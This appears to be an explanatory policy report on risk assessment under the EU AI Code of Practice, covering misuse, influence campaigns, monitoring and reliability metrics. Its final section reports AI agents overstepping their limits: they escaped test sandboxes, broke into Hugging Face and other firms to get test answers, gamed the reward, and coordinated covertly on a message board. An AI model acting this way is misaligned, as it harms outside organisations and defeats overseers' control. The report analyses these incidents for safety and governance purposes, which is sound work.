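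Other studies suggest that the effect depends heavily on the task. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, an OpenAI study of 100 people found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant benefit in planning biological threats. The policy institute RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists later studies with larger effects, including a controlled trial in which the ratios were 2.53 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.

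The largest effect in these studies was on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports on 57 novices. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience did long coding tasks. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

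This is consistent with the laboratory trial, because a person can copy a model's answer to a written question but can learn to handle cells only through practice. The fault tree shows which kind of study matters for a given scenario. If the attackers' hardest step is manual, the laboratory result is more relevant. In the water scenario, nearly all the work happens on a computer, so a provider should expect a model to help considerably more.

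### Monitoring after release

Providers can see what people do with a model only once it is in use. Measure 3.5 lists ways to monitor that use, including collecting users' reports, paying people who find flaws, analysing inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy, and watching software repositories, malware and public forums. A provider that builds its own products on the model must also monitor the model in those products.

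Signatories must also give independent evaluators free access to the model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. These evaluators may notice misuses that the provider's staff overlooked because of shared assumptions. A provider normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

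Monitoring can reveal misuse that the provider did not include in its scenarios, but it usually shows only part of an operation. A provider may see someone drafting 500 versions of a message about an unpaid parcel fee without seeing whether anyone sent them or any recipient paid.

### What the threat reports have found

Several providers publish accounts of the misuse they detect. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes ten cases of social engineering, covert influence and cyber threats, including a likely job scam from Cambodia. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group most likely sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude-based agents for cyber-espionage (Gardhouse et al.).

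OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) finds that people who misuse AI typically combine it with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes one case from that report, in which ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same person also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. Refusal training may not stop such requests because they look harmless, but OpenAI learned a good deal about the operations from the contents of the status reports.

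This pattern recurred in June 2026. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes accounts, probably from China, used to generate comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report*, account users also requested code to automate social media logins and had ChatGPT polish their work reports.

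OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes the most serious influence campaigns so far. In the Russian campaign, which OpenAI calls "Dark Clark", the operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America under a fictitious director, Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre's local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for and produced much of its material themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, among other things.

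According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. One report described impersonating an education authority in Peru to get schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. One such event did take place, and after a Polish news report about it, a Polish member of the European Parliament called for an entry ban on people who support Bandera.

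*OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes another episode, during protests in Bolivia. The group released a fake recording of a water-company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water supply, and the government had to deny the claim.

The operators of the Iranian campaign relied on ChatGPT more directly. They invented at least seven journalists and used it to write and pitch articles, mainly about the war between the United States and Iran. About a dozen outlets published almost 100 of the articles, though readers often showed little interest. OpenAI thought the activity resembled the work of a commercial firm for hire. It rated the Iranian campaign 4 and the Russian one 5 on its six-point impact scale, where most campaigns score 1 or 2.

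Providers' reports cover only the operations they catch and choose to publish, so they cannot show how common a misuse is. OpenAI also assigns the impact scores itself. The operators' own accounts are unreliable too, since NPR reports that the Russians took credit for events they had not caused. The official denials and published articles are better evidence because outsiders can check them. *Cheap Tricks*, an independent report by Graphika, a company that studies online influence, finds that some AI-assisted campaigns consist mainly of mass-produced, low-quality content that attracts little engagement.

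### What the providers had anticipated

OpenAI had anticipated influence campaigns in general for years. Its *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) concluded that such campaigns had not gained significantly larger audiences through its services. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at the company, said at the time in an interview published by LAist that operators struggled with putting content in front of people in a credible way more than with generating it.

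The October 2026 campaigns got round that difficulty by using other people's credibility. The Iranians relied on news outlets, and the Russians on a research centre with real researchers. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled much more to write articles that legitimate outlets would accept. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a recent precedent for the false front, in which accounts promoted a self-described "expert community".

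The tests of an earlier model, GPT-5, give less sign of this. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the model's system card (OpenAI's report on the tests) mentions elicitation techniques for cyber and self-improvement tests, but none specifically for influence campaigns. The summary covers only how OpenAI elicited the model's abilities, so it does not show that the company ignored the risk. In any case, a test of how well the model persuades people would have missed the Russians' main use of it. The Code has a similar gap. Its description of harmful manipulation concentrates on persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, and does not mention the office work behind a campaign.

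In the espionage case, the tests resembled the misuse more closely. The institute's summary for Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows that Anthropic gave the model a code editor and a command terminal in its cyber tests, so it was already examining what a model could do as an agent with tools, which is how the attackers used Claude. The company released Sonnet 4.5 at around the time of the campaign, so the tests were not strictly a prediction. A test of hacking ability also does not show how quickly the provider would notice a real intruder.

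### Slow or divided misuse

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that evaluations at set intervals are poorly suited to misuse that develops over a long time. Filters that examine one request at a time have a related weakness. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of a hijacked agent that advises on personal finance or health. Each answer may still look helpful, but over months the agent steers the user's choices by what it emphasises and leaves out.

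In addition to scheduled testing, signatories of the Code run lighter tests at trigger points they choose. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that follow the Code, suggests testing whenever effective computation doubles, after each stage of further training, and before the model gets new tools. These triggers only partly make up for the limits of scheduled testing, because they mostly follow changes in the model, and a user can begin a slow fraud while the model stays the same.

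Continuous monitoring can help providers identify misuse that isolated exchanges don't reveal. OpenAI (2025) describes looking for patterns in hostile users' behaviour across exchanges. An analyst might connect 40 accounts that each ask for a small piece of the same program, especially if they share a payment card or are active at the same hours. Connecting accounts is much harder when they are with different providers. OpenAI's February 2026 report notes that people may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, in which case each provider sees only part of it. Public threat reports help, but they usually appear after the operation has ended. Providers would need to warn each other privately and quickly to detect more of these operations while they are under way.

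### Models that anyone can download

When people run a model on their own computers, its provider does not see their requests. Reflection AI can test how often Beam complies with harmful requests, but it cannot measure how often people who have downloaded the model make such requests.

Some of the Code's monitoring methods still work. A provider can search public repositories for modified copies of its model, malware for traces of it, and forums for discussions of it. These searches may find a version that someone shares openly, but not one that a fraudster keeps private. Open release also helps by letting many more researchers examine the model. They may find weaknesses that the provider missed, but this does not reveal who is misusing the model.

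The provider therefore has to do more of the work before release. It should test the model on the assumption that someone will remove its safeguards. It can also offer the model as an online service first and release the weights later, which the Code lists as an example of a safeguard. Several months of monitored use would reveal common misuses, but would reveal less about careful criminals, who have good reason to wait until they can download the weights.

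### Privacy

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and legal troubles, and companies give them confidential documents. EU data protection law limits what data providers may collect and how long they may keep it, and some business customers require them to store nothing. The Code allows for these limits and recommends privacy-preserving logging.

Because serious misuse is rare, even an accurate filter can flag far more innocent conversations than criminal ones. Suppose 1,000 out of a billion conversations with a model are part of a serious crime, and an automated filter catches 99% of these while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 990 criminal conversations and about a million innocent ones. If staff read every flagged conversation, they would intrude on roughly 1,000 innocent conversations for each criminal one.

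A provider can reduce the intrusion by waiting for several warnings before anyone reads a user's conversations. If the same filter's errors are independent, an innocent user who has 20 conversations has about a 2% chance of at least one false alarm and about a one-in-a-million chance of three or more. In practice the errors are not independent, because a crime novelist or a security researcher will set off the filter repeatedly. Staff can learn to recognise such users, and the provider can delete everyone else's records after a short period.

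This method also gives a criminal a reason to spread the work across many accounts so that none of them attracts three warnings. To connect the accounts, the provider needs payment details, network addresses and times of use, which are also personal data. It can keep these longer than the conversations because they reveal less about what people said, but it still has to justify keeping them for millions of users who have done nothing wrong.

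## Reliability and how it is measured

A model can also cause harm when nobody misuses it. A hospital may use one for the purpose its provider advertises, follow every instruction, and still get a wrong dose. How often that happens depends on the model's reliability, meaning how consistently it does what it is supposed to do across repeated runs, varied inputs and changed conditions.

### What reliability means

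Several other properties are easy to confuse with reliability. The table shows how they differ for a model that reads the amount due on each of a company's invoices.

| Property | What it means for the invoice model |
|---|---|
| Capability | It can read a smudged invoice, at least with good instructions and several attempts |
| Average accuracy | It gets 95% of all invoices right |
| Robustness | It still gets 95% right after suppliers change their layouts |
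| Calibration | When it reports 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time |
| Alignment | It behaves as the company intends and does not, for example, alter amounts to make the totals match |
| Reliability | It gets the same invoice right today, tomorrow and in a new layout |

Reliability includes robustness, which is how well a model performs when conditions change. A model that misreads an invoice the same way every time is consistent but unreliable, because its task is to read the invoice correctly. Good calibration lets a clerk pick out the invoices worth checking by hand, though it does not prevent errors. Someone testing for dangerous capabilities wants the model's best result and may allow it 50 attempts, while someone testing reliability wants to know how it did on all 50.

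Researchers sometimes define reliability more broadly. After surveying fields such as aviation and nuclear power, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide it into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Predictability includes calibration, and safety concerns how often a model breaks set rules and how bad the consequences are. Their definition excludes deliberate attacks and the alignment of a model's values. For systems that keep a memory or act on the outside world, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability, which are roughly whether the system can recover from a failure and whether people can keep it under control.

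### Where the Code places reliability

Appendix 1.3.2 of the European Commission's Code of Practice classes "lack of performance reliability" and the tendency to "hallucinate" as propensities (ways a model tends to behave) rather than capabilities. This makes sense, because reliability describes what a model usually does, not the best it can do.

The classification affects risk tiers because, under Measure 4.1, signatories define the tiers in terms of capabilities and may add propensities. A model therefore moves up a tier when it becomes more capable, but not necessarily when it becomes less reliable. The Code also sets no minimum level of reliability and prescribes no way to measure it.

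Some of the glossary's examples of sound testing are useful for measuring reliability, such as using large enough samples and repeating an evaluation under different conditions. The glossary also calls for reproducibility, but that is a property of the test. If a model fails three out of ten trials this week and three out of ten next week, the result is reproducible but the model is still unreliable.

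Under Measure 7.3, the Model Report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. The samples help the AI Office understand a test, but five are too few to estimate an error rate well. If 10% of a model's outputs are wrong, five random samples will contain no error 59% of the time.

### Repeated attempts

Let *p* be the probability that a model succeeds at a task in one attempt. If *k* attempts are independent, then

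probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

probability of success every time = pᵏ

If a model has a probability p = 0.9 of succeeding on each attempt and makes k = 8 attempts, it is almost certain to succeed at least once, but the probability that it succeeds all eight times is only about 0.43. AI researchers call the first measure pass@k and the second pass^k. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run eight versions of a program and keep the one that works, while pass^k suits an airline that must handle the same refund request correctly for eight customers.

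An average across tasks does not reveal either figure. A model that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has the same average accuracy as one that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth. The first has a 43% chance of completing a given task eight times in a row, while the second will do so on 90% of tasks. The second model is much easier to work with once people know which tasks it fails.

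Real models fall in between. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for an agent (a model that works through a task with software tools) based on GPT-5. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its average success rate was 50%, and it would succeed in all of six attempts on about 34% of the tasks. Someone who knew only the average and assumed that all the tasks were equally hard would expect less than 2%.

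Even "every time" is a rough label, because METR normally runs each task only six times. A model with a true success rate of 90% has a 53% chance of succeeding on all six runs.

### Long tasks and wide use

Small error rates add up over a long task. If a task has 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole task about 82% of the time. With 100 steps, the figure falls to 37%. To complete the 20-step task 99% of the time, the model would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

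This calculation assumes that one wrong step ruins the task. An agent that corrects half its mistakes has an effective error rate of 0.5% per step and completes the 20 steps about 90% of the time. But an early mistake can make later ones more likely, for example when an agent copies a wrong figure into every later calculation.

Errors also add up across users. If a model gives one harmful answer in 100,000 and produces 500 million answers a day, it gives 5,000 harmful answers a day, or about 1.8 million a year. A provider would struggle to find such a rare error before release. It would need to test about 300,000 representative answers and find no harmful ones to be 95% confident that the rate was no higher than one in 100,000.

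According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, most failures in systems of agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic, so a provider needs to know what the catastrophic ones look like as well as how many there are.

### Errors that many products share

Risk depends on whether errors happen together as well as on how many there are. Consider 100 hospital products, each with a 1% chance of failing on any given day. On average, one fails each day. If the products fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in ten million. If they all depend on one model and fail only when it does, the average is still one failure a day, but on one day in 100 every product fails at once. A city can usually manage when one hospital has to send its patients elsewhere, but not when every hospital has to do so at the same time.

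Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. If two independent systems each miss 1% of dangerous drug interactions, together they miss only 1 in 10,000 of them. If both use the same model and make the same mistakes, the second check adds nothing, although it may reassure the doctor.

One advantage is that the provider can correct a shared error once for everyone, at least if it controls the copies in use. The Code takes account of the danger in Appendix 1.2.2, which lists the ability to set off chain reactions as a contributing characteristic of a risk, and in Appendix 1.3.3, which lists the number of business users and end-users as a potential source of systemic risk.

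### How consistent AI agents are

Rabanser and colleagues tested in detail the reliability of 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline section of τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. The τ-bench section simulates customer service at an airline. It originally had 50 tasks, but the team used only 26 because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest.

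Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness where possible, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and the load on the provider's computers. They also tested five rewordings of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, changed data formats, and asked the models how confident they were in their work.

Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and very small ones on GAIA. Models that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They usually chose similar kinds of action on each run but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a problem.

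The models performed well when tools broke or data formats changed, but many performed worse when the researchers only reworded the instructions. This is a problem for providers because customers will phrase the same request in many ways.

Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Models' ability to distinguish their successes from their failures improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. This ability is separate from calibration. A model that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence after every one is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to identify which tasks it failed. Recent models also broke fewer of the airline's rules. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

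To measure consistency of outcome, Rabanser and colleagues calculate (2p − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and then average the results. A task scores 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. A model that fails every run of every task therefore gets a perfect score, so the score means little without the model's accuracy. With only five runs per task, the score also tends to be slightly too high, because a model with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

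Accuracy guarantees high consistency only when it is close to perfect. Under the formula, a model with an average accuracy of 99% has a consistency score of at least 0.96, but at 80% the score can be anything from 0.36 to 1. One could object that a capable enough model will be reliable anyway, and this objection will become stronger as models approach perfect scores, but only for the tasks on which they do.

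The study is limited because its two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, 26 tasks is a small sample, and a language model judged whether the agents had broken the rules. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. The results are good evidence that accuracy and reliability can improve at different rates, but a provider needs its own figures for a new model.

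### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a task takes a human expert. It estimates this time for each task, then fits a curve to the model's results to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80% are the model's 50% and 80% time horizons. They describe the difficulty of the work, not how long the model spends on it.

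*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a collection of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. A 20% failure rate is far too high for most work that nobody checks. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Extending the curve through GPT-5's two figures would put its 99% horizon at about half a minute.

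That last figure is only an illustration, since it depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take a person two minutes were nearly as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. High-reliability horizons for a model like GPT-5 fall in or near this range, so they are especially uncertain.

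Current models complete much longer tasks. METR's latest measurements were published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is presumably the usual 50% horizon. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth as long, as it was for GPT-5, it would be around one working day.

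Time horizons are far shorter on real work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with estimates for the same models based on METR's measurements. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google.

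Both kinds of measurement can be right because they concern different work. METR's original tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the results, whereas an employee's request may depend on last month's meeting and have no single correct answer. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. That result concerns quality more than consistency, but it is another reason not to assume that a model that is reliable on a benchmark will be reliable in an office.

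METR's figures also have wide margins of error. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because there were too few long tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A provider can therefore use the trend to anticipate what its next model may do, but should not tell customers that a model is dependable for tasks up to a certain length.

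### Hallucination and other factual errors

A chatbot's false answer can be copied from a source or made up, and only the second is a hallucination. A chatbot that gives last year's voting deadline may have copied it correctly from an old web page, whereas one that invents a quotation has no source. Better search may fix the first problem but not necessarily the second. Most recent studies of chatbots count both kinds of error together, so their error rates are not strictly hallucination rates.

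*The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* describes a Forum AI study of chatbots' answers about the news. The answers contained inaccuracies 26% of the time for "evergreen" questions, whose answers change slowly, and 44% of the time for breaking news. The chatbots also attributed quotations to the wrong public figures hundreds of times. Given the higher error rate for breaking news, a provider can foresee that its model will be less reliable about a disaster on the day it happens, when many people will be asking.

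The largest recent test concerned the American midterm elections of November 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports the results for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. The consultancy Dewey Digital collected 151,872 answers from seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode. The questions were Google autocomplete suggestions, used verbatim, and covered 63 close races.

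In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics stated a fact that was wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or voting on the wrong day. At that rate, a million such answers would include 59,000 that could mislead someone, though many of the people who received them would check elsewhere or would not have voted anyway.

The average hides large differences between products, as well as differences between users. According to Gardner, about a third of Claude's answers on voting contained wrong or outdated information, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In three states, 32% of responses to voting questions in Spanish were refusals, errors or missing answers, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A refusal does not misinform anyone, and a chatbot can improve its accuracy by refusing more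 often, but a Spanish speaker who gets no answer still receives a worse service.

In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported on the study for NPR and raised the concern that chatbots could influence voters' decisions. NPR also ran its own test, in which four of five chatbots produced lists of candidates to vote for, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. The non-profit tested whole products, including their search tools and instructions, so a poor result does not show that the underlying model was at fault.

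One of the errors Bot Mutiny reports is that Claude gave registration deadlines for a congressional district in Michigan that were later than the real ones. If Claude gave the same dates to everyone who asked, those voters would all make the same mistake in the same district, which could decide a close race. Random errors spread across the country would be less likely to change a result. Whether shared errors like this are a systemic risk in law depends on the criteria in Article 3(65).

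Other election studies report higher figures, partly because they count different things. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study that found nearly a third of voting answers incomplete or outdated, though an incomplete answer may contain nothing false. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports error rates of up to 48% for basic information in a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides, each of which contains many facts and so has many chances to be wrong.

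Error rates should also be compared with those of the tools people would otherwise have used. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment with the ratings company NewsGuard, chatbots mostly rejected false stories spread by foreign states. They exposed users to false information uncritically less often than ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. A chatbot may therefore be better than a search engine for some kinds of questions but dangerous for others.

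### Accidents and misuse

Low reliability causes accidents but also hinders people who want to do harm, so making a model more reliable can reduce the risk of accidents while increasing the risk of misuse. For example, a fraudster loses the victim if the model forgets the invented bank's name halfway through a conversation. Raising the success rate of each step from 95% to 99% raises the chance of completing a 20-step task from 36% to 82%, whether the task is a hospital's monthly billing or a break-in at a water company.

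The two effects can differ in size. A business needs nearly every use to go well, while an attacker who can see a failure and try again needs only one success. If a model succeeds half the time, ten independent attempts give the attacker a 99.9% chance of at least one success. Raising the success rate to 90% hardly helps the attacker but cuts the business's failures by four-fifths.

Reliability matters much more to an attacker when failures have serious consequences or are hard to notice. A novice trying to grow a virus may not learn for weeks that an instruction was wrong, and a failed bomb may attract the police. In such cases, good calibration also helps the attacker, who can better tell which instructions need checking. A provider that assesses misuse should therefore ask how quickly the person in its scenario could detect a failure, and at what risk or expense.

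A more reliable model doesn't always reduce accidents, because people may check it less. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in every 1,000 invoices and an alert clerk catches 95 of them, so five get through. A better model makes only ten errors, but the clerk has grown used to good results and catches three, so seven get through. Rabanser and colleagues recommend stricter reliability requirements for agents that act without human review, and note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts on its own. The invoice example suggests that a provider should also find out how much review actually takes place.

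None of this justifies leaving a model generally unreliable as a defence against misuse. That would harm every honest user, and the protection would last only until a competitor released a better model. The Code encourages providers to reduce dangerous uses while preserving beneficial ones, and Measure 5.1 accordingly includes training a model to give unhelpful responses to certain requests. Such training deliberately makes the model less reliable for a narrow purpose, but it can also endanger legitimate researchers, who may not realise that a vague or incomplete answer is deliberate. An open refusal would be safer for them.

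The double effect also matters when deciding whether a model is "similarly safe or safer" and so qualifies for lighter treatment under the Code. A new version that makes fewer mistakes may not qualify with respect to weapons or cyberattacks, even if its benchmark scores have barely changed, because its greater reliability could foreseeably increase those risks.

### The reliability of safeguards

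The same formulas apply to safeguards. If a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. Blocking the account after a few attempts may therefore reduce the risk more than slightly improving the filter. In practice, attackers learn from each refusal, so their attempts are not independent and the filter is weaker than its average block rate suggests.

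Providers often combine several safeguards. Two that each miss 5% of dangerous requests will together miss only 0.25% if their failures are independent. But if both are language models with similar training, the same disguised request may get past both, and the combined miss rate could be close to 5%. A provider should measure how often the safeguards fail together before it multiplies their failure rates.

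Measure 4.1 requires the safety margin to account for the possibility that people will circumvent, deactivate or subvert the safeguards. Ordinary faults can also disable safeguards, for example when a software update disconnects a filter. Products that other companies build on the same model may lack safeguards that the provider's own app has.

Testing a safeguard once, with one wording, gives little idea of its reliability. The sensitivity to rewording that Rabanser and colleagues found in ordinary tasks may well affect refusals, and a model that refuses a request in English may answer it in another language. Providers can apply the methods that work for agents by repeating each dangerous request, rewording and translating it, and sending it through every interface customers use. They should do the same with harmless requests that look dangerous, because a safeguard that blocks a nurse's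 question about an overdose has also failed.

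## Harm from models that act outside their instructions

An AI model can cause harm by pursuing a legitimate task through means that nobody asked for or would have allowed. Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to book a room in a full hotel, and the agent exploits a flaw in the hotel's website to cancel another guest's reservation and free a room. The traveller may be quite satisfied, because the harm falls on the other guest. This differs from an ordinary error, such as booking the wrong night, and from misuse, such as a fraudster having the agent make 500 false bookings.

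In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

### How the Code covers such behaviour

Appendix 1.3.2 of the Code lists misalignment with human intent, collusion with other AI systems and "lawlessness" among a model's propensities, along with unreliability and hallucination. A model is lawless in this sense if it acts without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in its position would have, or for the legally protected interests of those it affects. The comparison with a person is needed because a model has no legal duties of its own. An employee who hacked a website to cancel a stranger's booking would normally be breaking the law, so an agent that does the same is behaving lawlessly.

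These propensities are sources of risk, and the most obvious systemic risk they lead to is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories must always assess this risk. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the European Commission names it among the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address. People also lack control of a model while they do not know what it is doing, even if they could switch it off.

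### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents ran in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct internet access, and OpenAI had left off many of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got out through a service meant only for installing software, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers.

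An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and, according to OpenAI's technical report, downloaded four private code repositories. The main intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and the next day connected it with Hugging Face, which had already disclosed the attack.

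OpenAI blames four patterns of behaviour: cheating to obtain a reward, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating with other agents without authorisation, and adopting other agents' goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

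The agents behaved differently. One described the attack in its reasoning log as "arguably unauthorized". Another waited until a third posted "GO", then proceeded as if it had permission. Some refused to take part. This inconsistency is dangerous when a company runs many agents at once. If each of 1,000 independent agents declines 99% of the time, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 99.996%. If the agents share a message board, that one can pass what it has found to the others.

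After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software used with the model in ChatGPT. The model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons. Providers therefore cannot assume that a model that behaves well in a product will also behave well in a laboratory with the safeguards off.

### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, each affecting a different organisation. In each, a Claude model reached the internet from a third party's test environment, or while interacting with one, and gained unauthorised access to the organisation's real systems. GovTech's *Anthropic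 Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* adds that neither Anthropic nor the organisations noticed at the time.

The Anthropic incidents seem to have had a different cause from OpenAI's. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, attributes them to misconfigured test environments and dates them to between April and July. Capacity quotes Anthropic as explaining that its prompt had told Claude it was in a simulation and had no internet access.

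In these incidents, Anthropic had wrongly told the model that everything around it was simulated, so when it attacked a real company it was arguably following its instructions. This makes them a less clear case of misalignment than the Hugging Face break-in, where some agents acknowledged in their logs that the target was out of bounds. Still, a careful human tester who came across what looked like a real firm's data would stop and ask. Under the Code's definition of lawlessness, it also matters whether there were signs that the systems were real and how the model responded to them.

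### Whether the incidents were foreseeable

Both companies had already published evidence of similar behaviour in their system cards. OpenAI's card for its o1 model, from September 2024, describes a hacking exercise in which the target failed to start because of a fault. The model found a misconfigured control interface on the computer running the test, used it to start a new copy of the target, and read the answer. OpenAI considered this benign but said it had elements of power-seeking. As in July 2026, the task could not be done as intended, and the model found a way out of the intended environment and a shortcut to the answer, but o1 stayed on OpenAI's own machines.

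Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 is less closely related. It reports tests in which the model, given instructions that encouraged it to act boldly, locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and the authorities when it found apparent wrongdoing.

OpenAI also had much more recent warnings. In late May 2026, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, according to the OpenAI technical report, security staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym test and advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken over the software-installation service. OpenAI removed the agents' credentials and blocked the routes it knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

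By 7 July at the latest, a careful provider should have foreseen that agents in a hacking test, with weakened safeguards, could leave the sandbox and attack an outside system to find answers. That scenario would have been useful without identifying the particular flaws the agents used, which nobody could have foreseen and several of which were unknown even to the software's makers. The case that a provider should have foreseen the scenario before late May is weaker, since OpenAI had tested its sandbox and had some reason to trust it.

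Three warnings stand out in hindsight but may have looked minor among many other alerts. OpenAI itself concludes, "with the benefit of hindsight", that some early signals should have led to a faster response. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the message board was, but that is a poor defence under an objective standard, because others in the company had seen it in May.

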